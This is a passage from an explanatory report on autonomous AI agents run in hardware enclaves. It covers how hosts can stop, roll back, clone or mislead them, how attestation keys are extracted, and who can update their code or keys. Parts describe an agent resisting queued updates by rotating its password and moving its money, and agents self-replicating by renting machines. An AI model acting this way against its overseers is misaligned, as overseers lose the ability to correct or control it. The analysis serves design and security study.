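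A short pause is harder to notice and can be more useful to the host. If the host freezes a trading agent for ten minutes while a price falls, the agent will sell too late. *Triad* (2023), a design for trustworthy clocks in enclaves, points out that a program in an older SGX enclave can't measure how long a freeze lasted. The host can also starve the agent by giving it very little processor time. From outside, a starved agent looks much like one whose model provider is slow.

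Nothing inside a single machine can prevent this. The only real remedy is a second machine that the same host doesn't control.

### Cutting and delaying traffic

All the agent's network traffic passes through the host. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a hostile host can intercept, delay, reorder, drop and replay messages. Encrypted connections expose replayed messages, so the host can do little more than drop or delay traffic.

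The host can also see where each connection goes, when it opens and how much data it carries. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI company's enclave product, lists timing, message sizes and the model's name as things an observer may still learn. So a host could block X and leave OpenRouter alone, or cut the agent off from X for the hour after someone asks it an awkward question in public. But the host couldn't suppress only the posts that criticise it, because it can't read a post before X publishes it. If the host removes one message from an encrypted connection, every later message on that connection fails too.

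Developers can further limit the host's choices by hiding where the agent's traffic goes. Dstack TEE's *dstack examples*, a collection of sample programs, includes one that connects to Tor, a network that relays traffic through several volunteers' computers. If an agent sent everything through Tor, its host could see only that it was using Tor, and so could block either all of its traffic or none of it. However, some websites may treat visitors from Tor with suspicion.

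### Restoring an old disk

An enclave's memory is lost when the machine stops, so anything that must survive a restart has to be stored on a disk, which the host controls. Dstack encrypts the disk with a key that the host never sees. But the host can still replace the current data with an older copy, which is called a rollback. The program can open the older copy because it was encrypted with the same key.

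Suppose the imaginary agent that gives one artist $50 a day from a $10,000 fund records the date of its last payment on its disk. The host copies the disk in the morning and waits for the agent to pay. Then it stops the machine, restores the copy and restarts the agent. The code finds no payment for today, so it makes another. After 200 payments the fund is empty, even though nobody has changed the code and every quote is still valid.

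Anyone watching Ethereum would see the repeated payments, but only after the money was gone. The developers could prevent the theft by keeping the fund in a smart contract that pays out at most $50 a day, since the host can't restore an old copy of Ethereum.

For other data, Zhou and colleagues suggest a monotonic counter, a number that only goes up. The program increases it with every important change, saves it with the data, and rejects any data whose number is lower than the latest one recorded. Developers have to add the counter themselves and keep the latest number somewhere the host can't roll back, because a counter on the same disk would be rolled back with the data. Miller's *Auditing a project* also leaves rollback protection to each program's developer.

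### Running two copies

If tee_hee_he kept its password only in memory, nobody could have made a working copy of the agent. Starting its program a second time would have produced an agent with the same measurement but no access to the account. An agent that gets its keys from a key-management service is much easier to duplicate, because the service may give the same keys to every approved copy. Phala's cloud service, for example, can clone a confidential virtual machine onto another server with one command.

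Two copies of an agent can do harm even if both follow their code exactly. They might spend the same money on different trades, or sign contradictory promises with the same key. The contradiction would be good evidence of cloning, but someone would have to compare the two promises to find it.

Developers could require each copy to hold a lease, an entry in a smart contract that names one copy as active for the next hour. A copy that can't renew its lease must stop acting. This works only if the copy can tell when the hour is over.

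### Giving the agent the wrong time

A processor has a counter that ticks at a steady rate. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel TDX detects a host's attempt to shift the counter that a confidential virtual machine sees, and that AMD has a similar feature. The counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the date, which has to come from the host or a server on the internet. *Auditing a project* warns that the platform supplies no trusted clock, so an auditor has to examine where each program gets its time.

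A timed release like tee_hee_he's depends on an accurate clock. If the program took the date from its host, the host could have set the date a week ahead on the first day, and the program would have printed the password to its log. The agent would have kept posting normally, so followers would have noticed nothing. The makers don't seem to have said how their program counted the seven days.

A better source is an authenticated time server, whose answers the host can't forge. One of the *dstack examples* is a timed decryption program that uses such a server, run by the internet company Cloudflare. The host can still delay the messages, and the usual calculation shows how much that achieves. The program notes the time *T*₁ when it sends a request and *T*₄ when the answer arrives, both by its own clock. The server adds the times *T*₂ and *T*₃ when it received the request and replied. The program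 then estimates how far its clock is behind:

θ = (*T*₂ − *T*₁ + *T*₃ − *T*₄) / 2

If the host delays the request by a time *D*, then *T*₂, *T*₃ and *T*₄ all increase by *D*. The estimate therefore increases by *D*/2, and the program sets its clock that far ahead. To move the clock forward by seven days, the host would have to delay one request by fourteen days. A program that gives up on a request after four seconds limits this error to about two seconds.

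A timed release can avoid even that error if the code waits until it receives a date later than the release date from an honest server. The host can delay the release by blocking the server, but can't bring it forward. A lease has the opposite problem, since a host running two copies gains if the old one treats its one-hour lease as valid after it has expired. The protected counter helps here because the copy can count the hour from when it requested the lease, without needing the date.

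Other clocks need more care. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) notes that the owner of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many servers, can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the fastest rate, a seven-day count would end after about 5.3 days. In *Triad*, enclaves on several machines shared the time, but one hostile host could speed up its own enclave's clock and push the others' clocks ahead too. Bettinger and colleagues fixed this by having the enclaves compare clocks without adjusting them to match. An enclave whose clock disagrees with too many others must stop giving out the time. Their design works as long as hostile hosts control fewer than half the machines.

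### When stopping becomes steering

Suppose the grant-giving agent fetches each artist's latest work from that artist's own website. The host can't read the pages, but it can see the five addresses the agent connects to and block four of them. The model then receives one portfolio and four error messages, and will probably choose the only artist whose work it can see. If the host does this every day for a week, its favourite collects $350, the same worst case as if a stranger secretly controlled the model.

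The developers can prevent this by having the code make no grant unless all five websites answer. The host can then stop the day's grant but can't choose who receives it. Fetching all five portfolios from one website over one connection would also help, since the host couldn't easily tell them apart. In general, a host can steer an agent by dropping traffic if the agent's code carries on with whatever data still arrives.

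Rollback can let the host use even a small leak to influence the agent. On days when the model returns zero, the agent makes no payment and so doesn't contact Ethereum, which the host can notice without reading any messages. If the host wants the fund to spend more, it can restore the morning's disk and have the agent query the model again. Suppose the model returns zero 40% of the time, independently on each attempt. With up to three retries, the share of days without a grant falls from 40% to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. The agent could hide whether it made a payment by contacting Ethereum every day.

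A host can also extort the agent by threatening to stop it. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $20,000 and the only copy of the key is in the machine's memory. If the agent's code lets its model pay anyone, the host could demand almost the whole sum, since refusing would mean losing all of it. If the agent has a backup and can restart elsewhere for $100, the host can demand only about $100. If the code can't make such payments at all, the host gains nothing by threatening the agent, though it might still demand money from the agent's followers or from people who own a token connected with it.

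Whether a host can "only" stop an agent depends on the agent's code. tee_hee_he did little except write posts, so a host that cut its connections would mostly have just stopped the posts.

### When the operator owns the machine

Enclaves were designed mainly to let customers who rent cloud computers keep their data from the cloud company, which has a reputation to protect and little interest in any one customer's secrets. An enclave-hosted agent may instead need protection from its operator, who may also own the machine. The operator knows what the agent is worth and can work on the hardware at home for as long as necessary.

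*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. Glaze calls it a bad idea, even in an ordinary cloud, to treat the host as an enemy that the technology must defeat. Glaze thinks enclaves are useful because they make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. That argument gives an agent's followers little reassurance if the operator is also the host, because the operator has no customers to lose.

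Two attacks published in 2025, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment can extract the keys that sign attestation quotes. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes and produced a forged TDX quote that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. No software update can fix the weakness.

An operator with these keys could run the agent on a laptop and still show followers a valid quote, so the quote alone can't convince anyone who suspects the operator has the machine at home.

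### Proving where the machine is

One reply is to prove that the machine is in a data centre whose guards would keep the operator away from the hardware. An ordinary attestation quote doesn't show this. *Physical integrity* points out that anyone can start Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the quote with evidence from the server's TPM. When an operator rents a whole server and installs the host software, the method works roughly like this:

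1. The data centre's owner issues a certificate for the TPM in the server.
2. When the server starts, the processor measures the host software and records the result in the TPM.
3. The TPM releases a signing key only if the host software matches an approved version.
4. The enclave puts a hash of the matching public key in the report data of its own quote.
5. The checker sends a fresh random number and receives two signed statements, one from the enclave and one made with the TPM's key. The checker verifies that both include the number and that their overlapping measurements agree.

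The last two steps are meant to catch an operator who runs the agent at home and forwards the TPM's part of the check to an honest server in the cloud. The method still requires trust in the data centre's owner. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

A proof of location keeps the operator from physically accessing the chips, but an operator who rents the server can still stop it, and Rezabek and colleagues' guarantees don't cover such denial of service. The check on the host software could also prevent the operator from restoring old disks or cloning machines. If the approved version had no command for either, the operator would have to install different software, and the TPM would then withhold the key. Rezabek and colleagues tested a prototype on Google's rented servers.

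How much an agent's developers can prove depends on where they rent, and *Physical integrity* found large differences in 2026:

| Host | Evidence that the machine is in its data centre |
|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Amazon signs the attestation itself |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft certifies a key of the machine's virtual TPM |
| Google, ordinary confidential virtual machines | None yet; reportedly in development |
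| OVH, OpenMetal | None |
| Phala Cloud | Human witnesses confirm who has the hardware |

The witnesses belong to a project, also called Proof of Cloud, that several blockchain companies support. The project plans to adopt the TPM method but hadn't done so when *Physical integrity* appeared, and its public register of checked hardware wasn't yet searchable. Intel has also published a standard that would let any hosting company sign a statement about the processors it controls, but the software for it wasn't ready. Followers of tee_hee_he had no such evidence.

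### Moving to another host

A host that stops an agent does less harm if the agent can move to another machine. Moving was difficult in older designs because the chip derived the storage key from its own secret, so no other chip could decrypt the data. Dstack's key-management service instead ties the key to the application. The agent can keep an encrypted backup with any storage company, and a new machine that passes attestation receives the key and restores the backup. In its list of remaining risks, the *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* for dstack-cloud, the version of Dstack that runs on large public clouds, recommends spreading important programs across regions and providers.

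Somebody still has to start the new machine. An agent could in principle do this itself by renting machines and starting its own copies, which would amount to self-replication. On Phala's service, the person who deployed the agent can start, stop and delete its virtual machines, so an operator with that account can switch the agent off even though Phala owns the servers.

Extra hosts also make secrets less safe. Suppose each of five hosts has a 10% chance of shutting down in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five shut down is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 2% chance of extracting the agent's keys, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%, and one is enough to take over the account. *Physical integrity* describes the same conflict, in which more hosts make it easier to catch a machine that gives wrong results, but each host that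 holds a secret is another place where the secret can leak. Splitting the keys among the hosts would help, but it would slow operation and increase network traffic.

### Publishing a heartbeat

Followers could detect much of this interference if the agent regularly published a signed message, called a heartbeat, on a blockchain. Each hour it might record a number one higher than the last, a hash of its stored data and the hash of the newest block it had seen. The agent must have written each entry after that block was created and before the entry was added to the blockchain.

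A missing entry would reveal that the agent had stopped or lost its connection. A repeated number would suggest a rollback or a second copy. The agent's code could also hold posts to X until it confirmed that its latest heartbeat was on the blockchain, so that a host couldn't block the heartbeat and let the posts through. None of this would prevent a shutdown or show who caused it.

Developers would have to build most of this themselves. The *dstack examples* include a program that lets an agent follow a blockchain without trusting a single server. That covers the reading half, but the examples don't include a heartbeat. zkSecurity's 2025 description of Dstack also lists an optional "secure_time" setting. It is part of the measured configuration file, so a checker can see whether an agent's developers switched it on.

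## Can the agent's code be updated without restoring human control?

When an agent moves to another machine, the copy there needs the old keys, so somebody has to decide which software may receive them. Whoever decides can also give the keys to different software. A new version of the agent could publish its password, send its money to the developers or take orders from a website while still running in a genuine enclave with a valid quote. So anyone who can replace the code while the agent keeps its keys can regain all the control that credential rotation removed.

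If nobody can change the code, nobody can fix a bug that leaks the password or adapt the agent when X changes its interface. The enclave platform also needs security patches, some of them urgent.

### How keys outlive a program

In Dstack's simplest mode, which Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery* recommends for tests and single machines, the enclave generates its own keys and seals them, or encrypts them so that only the same enclave can open them. If the sealing depends on both the chip's secret and the program's measurement, neither an altered program nor the same program on another chip can open the old data. This shuts out the operator, but the agent loses its keys if the machine breaks. Zhou and colleagues write that nobody can change the root key built into an Intel SGX chip, so a chip whose key has leaked stays unsafe even after a patch.

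A key-management service calculates the agent's keys instead of storing them:

*k* = KDF(*R*, *a*)

Here *R* is the service's root key, *a* is the agent's identifier, and KDF is a function that nobody can run backwards to find *R*. The same *R* and *a* always give the same *k*, so an agent that restarts elsewhere gets its old keys back.

Whether a new version inherits the keys depends on how *a* is defined. Zhou and colleagues define it as a hash of the application's code and configuration. Taken literally, this definition would give every new version different keys and lock it out of the old wallet. Phala's *dstack Whitepaper* instead uses an identifier registered on a blockchain, which on Phala's cloud is the address of the agent's own smart contract. Every version listed in the contract gets the same keys. In practice, the agent is therefore identified by its contract, and the contract's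 owner approves the code it can run.

### Who approves a new version

Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS* describes the contract as storing an owner, a list of approved configuration hashes and a list of approved machines. When the agent's virtual machine starts, the key-management service checks its quote, looks up the hash and the machine in the contract, and sends the keys only if both are listed. Phala's own servers can't write to the contract, so an intruder on those servers couldn't approve a new version.

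The owner is initially the wallet that deployed the agent. If the developers don't change this, one of them can approve new code with a single transaction that takes effect immediately. Phala considers this suitable only for development and testing. An agent run this way has no meaningful exclusive control with respect to that developer, even with a valid quote, although a takeover would leave a public record.

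A second contract, which Phala operates and many applications share, lists the approved operating systems and the identity of the key-management service. Phala's claim that there is "no Phala-operated allowlist in the middle" is true of the agent's code but not of the operating system it runs on. A malicious operating system could record the approved configuration hash and then run something else, so whoever approves operating systems could probably obtain any agent's keys.

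A small group holds that power. Lit Protocol runs its key service on Dstack, and its *Upgrade Governance* reports that a wallet controlled by Phala owns the shared contract on the Base blockchain, and that two of the wallet's three signers are enough to act. Phala's own *On-chain Governance Model* recommends five to seven signers for production and two or three for everything else, so the contract on which many agents depend has the number of signers that Phala advises outside production.

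An operator can also regain control through an old version of the code if it is still approved. According to Lit Protocol, an approved hash stays on the list until the owner removes it, and anyone who runs the deployment can go back to an earlier version without a new approval. Phala's *Upgrade Procedures* treats removing old versions as optional. Suppose version 1 of an agent had a bug that printed its password, and version 2 fixed it. If version 1 is still on the list, the operator can start it again and read the password without a vote or waiting period. A checker therefore has to read every approved version, not just the one running.

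### Who controls the root key

Anyone who learned *R* could calculate an agent's keys on a laptop, without changing its code or leaving any record. Phala's *TEEs Secured by Ethereum* (2025) places *R* in the service's own enclave.

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways to keep *R* from being lost. With simple duplication, the first machine generates *R* and copies it to others after checking their quotes. Every agent's keys stay available as long as one machine survives, but breaking any one enclave reveals them all. With threshold sharing, each machine has only a share of *R*, and an attacker needs a minimum number of shares, say three of five, to recover it. Zhou and colleagues say they have built both. *TEE-Bound VRF with Hardware-Agnostic Key Management*, a post on the Flashbots forum, lists the threshold method as future work, so a checker should ask which method a given service uses.

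The service also needs an accurate copy of the contract's list of approved versions. The threat model for dstack-cloud warns that a dishonest provider of blockchain data could supply a false list, and the service might send keys to an unapproved version. Nothing unusual would appear in Ethereum's real log. Phala's whitepaper says that each machine of the service runs a light client, a program that verifies blockchain data for itself, while the dstack-cloud threat model recommends comparing several independent providers. Without one of these precautions, an attacker could bypass any of the approval rules below.

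### Frozen code and forced patches

Developers can freeze an agent's code by transferring ownership of its contract to an address for which nobody has a key. Phala's *Multisig Governance* mentions this only as an accident to avoid, because a mistyped address ends updates "forever". Developers who do it deliberately should first remove all the old versions of the code and allow the agent to run on any machine. The owner also approves machines, so if only one is approved before the transfer, the agent can never move.

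Even then, the freeze is incomplete on Phala's shared service, because the configuration hash doesn't appear to cover the operating system and Phala could still replace it. This would let the agent receive security patches without its developers' involvement, but it would also leave Phala's signers with power over an agent that its developers describe as beyond human control.

A flaw found in January 2026 shows why somebody needs to be able to make such changes. Rahul Saxena, a researcher at Bluethroat Labs, discovered that Dstack's software for checking quotes did not verify which Intel component had signed them. According to Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026), the software could have accepted quotes from an unauthorised signer. A second flaw was that it reported machines with outdated or revoked security levels but did not reject them. Phala found no evidence of attacks and released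 the fixes by February.

Phala told users of its cloud that they didn't need to do anything, presumably because it had updated the shared services itself. Developers with their own installations had to upgrade the operating system. Those who wanted their contract to require up-to-date machines also had to upgrade the contract, which nobody could have done if it had no owner.

Chip security updates cause a similar problem. Intel occasionally raises the security level a machine must meet to count as up to date. Intel writes that cloud companies then need time to patch all their machines, and that it is relatively common for some to fall short in the meantime. A frozen agent that accepts only up-to-date machines might be unable to restart for days, but if it also accepts outdated ones, it might run on hardware with a published flaw.

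The key-management service may also need a new root key. Zhou and Yin assume in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust* that attackers can break enclaves. Dstack provides a handover period in which the old and new root keys both work, so that applications can re-encrypt their data before the old key disappears. An agent's wallet might also need a new address. If the frozen code has no instructions for moving to it, the agent will lose whatever remains at the old address.

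### Releasing the passwords and starting again

tee_hee_he's makers avoided the update problem by giving the agent a fixed term of seven days, after which they could repair the code and rotate the credentials again.

This method needs no signers and little trust in a key-management service. Followers know from the published code when the makers' exclusion will end, which is better warning than the other methods give. But during each renewal a person has the password, and the makers can use it for anything before they give it up again, or decide to keep it.

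A fault may go unrepaired for the whole term, so one that would be embarrassing at the start of a seven-day term could ruin the agent at the start of a two-year term. Timed release therefore suits short experiments and agents with little money. It is a poor choice for an agent that holds other people's savings, because the makers would repeatedly have the chance to take them.

### Several signatures and a delay

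A multi-signature wallet is a smart contract that acts only when enough of its signers agree. If the wallet must act through a timelock, approved changes also wait in a public queue. For production, Phala recommends approval by at least two thirds of the signers, for example four of six, followed by a delay of 24 to 72 hours. The signers should come from at least two organisations.

That last condition is weaker than it sounds, because one organisation could hold four of the six keys and approve everything alone. Approval requires two organisations to agree only if neither holds more than three keys. Even then, requiring several signatures gives very little protection if all six signers are friends of the developer.

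Suppose the six signers are truly independent and each has a 5% chance per year of having their key stolen. The chance that a thief gets at least four of the six keys in a year is then only about 1 in 11,600. An accidental freeze is much more likely, because losing three keys is enough to prevent any further update. If each signer also has a 5% chance per year of losing their key, the chance of a freeze is about 1 in 450.

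Now suppose that four signers of the grant-giving agent do turn hostile. Its contract belongs to a timelock with a 48-hour delay.

1. On Monday at 9:00 the fourth signer approves, and the wallet puts the change in the queue. Anyone can see the agent's contract address, the name of the function that approves a version, and a 32-byte hash.
2. Until Wednesday at 9:00 nobody can carry out the change. If the host starts the new version early, the key-management service refuses to send it the keys.
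3. On Wednesday somebody executes the change, which takes effect immediately.
4. The host restarts the machine with the new version. Phala estimates that this takes two to three minutes.
5. The new version receives the old keys and can empty the wallet or publish the password.

With a 24-hour delay, the attackers could begin on Saturday morning and finish on Sunday. They could also wait after the delay ends. Phala recommends that approved changes expire after 7 to 14 days, so followers may have to stay alert for that long.

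An honest repair and an attack would look identical in the queue, but followers can check whether anyone has published a configuration file and source code that match the hash. If nobody has, they should treat the update as an attack. Lit Protocol says its signers should confirm, before approving a version, that the image came from reviewed code in the public repository, that they can calculate the same hash themselves, and that someone has examined the differences from the previous version. Followers can do all of this too if the developers publish the files.

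Two days is a short time to find a well-hidden backdoor, and somebody has to be watching for updates. Phala Cloud can send an automatic alert when an update awaits approval, but only to addresses that the agent's team has registered. Followers would need their own program to watch the timelock. Phala's *Governance Operations* says that the queue is visible in the wallet's web interface and on block explorers, which are websites that display a blockchain's records.

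### What users and the agent could do in 48 hours

As Phala describes it, the delay gives outsiders time to object but no power to cancel the update. Users could withdraw their money, if the agent's code allows it, and warn others not to believe posts made after Wednesday. Persuading the host to switch off the old version wouldn't help, because the attackers could start the new one on another approved machine.

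The developers could give a separate group the right to cancel queued changes. A group with only a veto can't install its own code, so it is safer to trust than another set of signers. It could still block every repair, and a court could order it to do so.

The agent might also defend itself if its code monitored the queue. It could post a warning, return deposits, or replace its X password with a random one kept only in memory. The new version could calculate the old password from the service's key, but not the random one. The agent could also generate a new wallet key in the same way and transfer all its money to the new address.

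These defences fail if the host works with the signers. The host can switch the agent off while a change is queued and start the new version once the change takes effect, so the old code never gets a chance to react. An agent that avoids every queued change also can't accept a good one. As with rollback, a smart contract with a fixed daily limit protects the money more simply, because a new version of the agent can't alter the limit.

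The delay is a drawback in emergencies because Phala doesn't let anyone skip it, even to withdraw approval from a version with a known security hole. With a 72-hour timelock, the service could keep sending keys to that version for three days after the flaw became public. A copy that is already running keeps its keys even after the withdrawal. A sensible compromise would be to let signers remove versions immediately but make them wait to add any. The signers could then block a restart without notice, but they would still have to give notice before making the agent do something new.

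### What the signers' wallet looks like in practice

Lit Protocol's own service is far from the recommended settings. Any two of four signers can approve new code, and their approval takes effect immediately because there is no timelock. Lit Protocol stresses that no employee can change the production enclave alone, since somebody must also deploy the new version. But the company controls both the signing wallet and the deployment, so users are protected from one rogue employee but not from a decision by the company.

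The shared key-management contract has another weakness that a checker could easily miss. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* explains that this contract is itself upgradeable, so an authorised party can replace its rules while its address stays the same. A delay on new versions gives little protection if someone can replace the contract's rules without a delay. Phala advises developers to put such upgrades through the same signers and timelock, and to confirm afterwards that the timelock owns the contract.

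### Votes by token holders

The contract's owner can also be a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that decides by votes recorded by a smart contract, usually with one vote per token. In 2025 Phala gave the example of a DAO that runs a bot with private keys in an enclave and must approve any change to the bot's logic.

Control then belongs to whoever can win a vote. Suppose an agent's tokens are worth $1 million in total and the holders of 10% of them vote. An attacker who buys slightly more than 10% from people who don't vote can outvote everybody else for a little over $100,000, or somewhat more if the purchases drive up the price. If the agent controls $300,000, the attack could be profitable. The agent's makers may not need to buy any tokens, since they often keep a large share of the ones they create.

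The voting period gives followers warning, and a timelock, if there is one, usually adds a further delay. They still have to find out what code the proposed hash represents. Most small holders have little reason to read the code, so they will tend to defer to whoever sounds knowledgeable, who may well be the developers.

### Approval by the agent

The agent could technically own its contract through a key that exists only in its enclave, so no person would have the right to approve a new version.

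If the language model decides whether to accept an update, though, anyone who controls its replies can install any code by having it approve a single update. This removes the protection that fixed code gave the grant-giving agent. If the agent instead follows a fixed rule, such as accepting any version that two named auditors have signed, those two auditors together control its updates.

Requiring the agent's consent in addition to the signers' would be safer, because hostile signers couldn't update the code on their own. *ERC-8170*, a proposed Ethereum standard, has a similar rule for other decisions. It gives the agent its own key and requires its signature when its owner transfers or clones it. But a crashed agent couldn't sign an update, even though it needs repair the most. If the developers add an exception for an agent that has been silent for a month, the host can trigger it by cutting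 the agent off for that long.

### ERC-8181 and the agent that owns itself

*ERC-8181* (Cyan and Ruderman, 2025) proposes a standard for agents that belong to nobody else. Kieran Cyan, the first author, appears to be the AI agent used in their test. The proposal starts from a non-fungible token (NFT), which is a unique token. An older Ethereum standard, *ERC-6551*, lets each NFT have its own account, which the NFT's owner controls. Under ERC-8181, the developers send the NFT to its own account, so the account owns the token that controls it.

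This closed loop has no human owner. But an account can't start a transaction by itself, so the proposal adds executors, which are keys or contracts with permission to act for the agent. Antoine (2026), in *The Agent That Owns Itself*, lists six permissions, including making calls, transferring assets and managing executors. He also notes that the developers must appoint an executor before they close the loop. If they close the loop first, nobody can ever operate the account.

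The right to manage executors matters most, since whoever has it can appoint new ones. Ethernal's *What Does It Mean to Sell an AI Agent* describes a hypothetical competitor who offers $50,000 for such an agent. The seller can't transfer the token but can give the buyer's keys control of the agent. The agent's address and history stay the same, so followers might not notice that someone else controls it. The right to make calls may be almost as powerful. Unless the contract forbids it, an executor might make the account, which owns the token, send the token to someone else.

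Antoine advises checking the public record of executors. He writes that if a person's address ever had the right to manage the executors, the agent's claim to own itself is conditional. This test can catch some false claims, but passing it proves little, because an address looks the same whether its key is in an enclave or on the developer's laptop. The checker needs a quote that contains the executor's public key, and then has to find out who can update the program that uses it. If the developer can approve a new version through a contract like Dstack's, that version gets the executor's key and the developer controls the agent.

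Cyan and Ruderman recommend an enclave for the executor but don't require one, and they label agents without it "trust-dependent". In their December 2025 test, an agent used a key kept by Lit Protocol to record a hash of its own memory on a test network. According to Antoine, that key had permission only to make such records. The test showed that an agent could sign an entry without a person's approval, but not that it could manage its money or exclude its makers. The agent also depended on Lit Protocol, where two of four signers can change the current production enclave without delay. The test may have used an earlier version of Lit Protocol's network.

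The recovery rule can also restore human control. The executor regularly submits a proof that the agent is still running, and if the proofs stop for a set time, a nominee chosen in advance can take over. Antoine presents this as a remedy for an agent that starts burning its tokens, but under the rule he describes, the nominee can do nothing while the proofs continue. The host can stop them by switching the agent off until the time runs out, so an operator who is both host and nominee can take back a healthy agent.

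### Which claims survive

| Method | Who can put in new code | Delay and warning | What the makers can truthfully claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own wallet | The developer | None; a public record afterwards | That a takeover would be visible |
| Frozen code | Nobody through the agent's contract; on a shared service, Phala can change the layer below | None for changes to that layer | Exclusive control and irrevocability with respect to themselves |
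| Timed release | The makers, once the term ends | The whole term, announced at launch | Exclusive control and non-interference until a stated date |
| Four of six signers and a timelock | Any four signers | 24 to 72 hours; a public hash | Exclusive control until an update, if they have fewer than four keys |
| Token vote | Whoever wins the vote | The voting period and any timelock | The same, if they can't win a vote |
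| The agent's approval | Whoever controls the model's replies, or meets the fixed rule | None, unless the developers add a delay | The same, if they can't obtain the agent's approval |

Each claim depends on the other routes being closed, including old approved versions and the root key. ERC-8181 doesn't need its own row, because its executor's program has to use one of these methods.

Only frozen code keeps the makers out permanently, but its mistakes can never be fixed. For an agent that has to last, the best choice is probably a timelock on updates, with independent signers to approve them, a separate group that can veto them, and a fixed limit on the agent's spending. Its makers could then say that nobody can take control through an update without agreement from four named signers and 48 hours of public notice, though not that nobody can ever take control.

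## What do on-chain registries of agents show about who is in control?

A stranger who wants to deal with an agent first has to find the evidence about it. The quote for tee_hee_he was in a GitHub repository, but GitHub later banned the account that hosted it, and there was no standard place to look for copies or for the results of other people's checks. An on-chain registry, a smart contract that lists agents, could be that place. It gives each agent a number that stays the same when the agent moves to another website or machine. Checkers can record their findings under that number, and anyone can read the earlier entries.

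ERC-8004, "Trustless Agents", is a proposed Ethereum standard that defines on-chain registries of agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft in August 2025 to help agents from different organisations find one another and decide whom to trust.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later version of the specification, and Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a guide to the current contracts, describe three registries:

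| Registry | What an entry contains | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token, the agent's wallet address, and a link to a file with its name, description, web addresses and supported ways of earning trust | The token's owner, or an address the owner has authorised |
| Reputation | A numerical rating, up to two tags, and an optional link to a longer review | Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised addresses |
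| Validation | The agent's number, the validator's address, a hash of the material to check, a score from 0 to 100, a tag and the time of the last answer | The owner or an authorised address makes the request; only the validator named in it can answer |

Enclave attestation belongs in the third registry. The validator that checks the quote can be a person or company using its own computer, or a smart contract. De Rossi and colleagues described a contract that verifies the evidence and records a result only if it passes. This takes a lot of computation, and Ethereum limits how much a transaction can use. A contributor to the forum thread *ERC-8004* reported that checking an attestation can easily exceed the limit, and recommended checking many at once off the blockchain.

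### Many registrations, few working agents

The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, but the validation registry did not. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the validation registry only on test networks, while a working group finished the procedure for enclave attestation. In September, Singh's *What is ERC-8004?* (2026) reported that the registry was still not part of the official release and that the standard remained a draft. Developers who wanted to record an enclave validation on a main network had to use a separate provider or their own contract.

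Registrations have grown quickly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 on three blockchains by 13 May. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 386,665 on 26 blockchains on 3 August, and the data service ASPERN had read 941,317 by October. These totals are rough. Jin and colleagues' August figure for the Base blockchain, 40,591, is lower than Xiong and colleagues' May figure, so the two studies probably counted differently.

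Most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues examined did not lead to a usable agent:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |

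The third row covers about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total. Even these agents may not have been running, because the row counts services listed in the files whether or not they work. ASPERN contacted 2,579 agent hosts and got answers from 683.

Nobody seems to have counted how many registered agents run in enclaves. An agent's file can list "tee-attestation" as a supported way of earning trust, but the owner writes that file and can include the entry without having an enclave.

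Ratings reveal little about control, since a satisfied client usually can't tell whether the agent or a person did the work. They are also easy to fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first money from a common source. This isn't proof of coordination, since an exchange may be the first to fund many unrelated customers, but a forger hardly needs a group. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single new rating *v* can move the plain average to any target *t*:

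*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating on Base was $0.0027. Readers can guard against such manipulation by counting only ratings from reviewers they trust, or by using the median rating instead of the average.

### One registration, step by step

Suppose the developers of the grant-giving agent register it on a test network that has all three registries.

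1. Inside the enclave, the agent generates a key pair. Its Ethereum address, *A*, follows from the public key.
2. A developer registers the agent. The identity registry creates token number 900, assigns it to the developer's own wallet, *D*, and enters *D* as the agent's wallet too.
3. The agent signs a message with the private key of *A*, and the developer submits it. The registry verifies the signature and changes the agent's wallet from *D* to *A*.
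4. The enclave produces a quote with *A* in the report data. The developer puts the quote and a link to the source code in a file, then requests a validation, giving the validator's address and the file's hash.
5. The validator checks the quote, confirms that its measurement, *M*, matches the published code, and finds *A* in the report data.
6. The validator records a score of 100, with a link to a file of evidence that contains *M* and *A*.
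7. An artist who wants to apply for a grant looks up number 900. The artist makes sure that the validator is trustworthy, that the evidence contains *A*, and that *A* is still the agent's wallet. The artist then sends the agent a random number and verifies that it signs the number with the key of *A*.

The signature in step 3 proves that somebody has the private key of *A*, but only the quote connects that key to an enclave. The validation registry stores neither *M* nor *A*, so an artist who looks only at the score sees neither. The last step also catches impostors, who can copy the agent's public quote into their own entry but can't sign for *A*.

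The sample program *erc 8004 tee agent* fills the gap with an extra contract on Base's test network. The program registers the agent's identity, verifies its attestation and measurement, and records the enclave's key in a separate key registry.

### Who owns the entry

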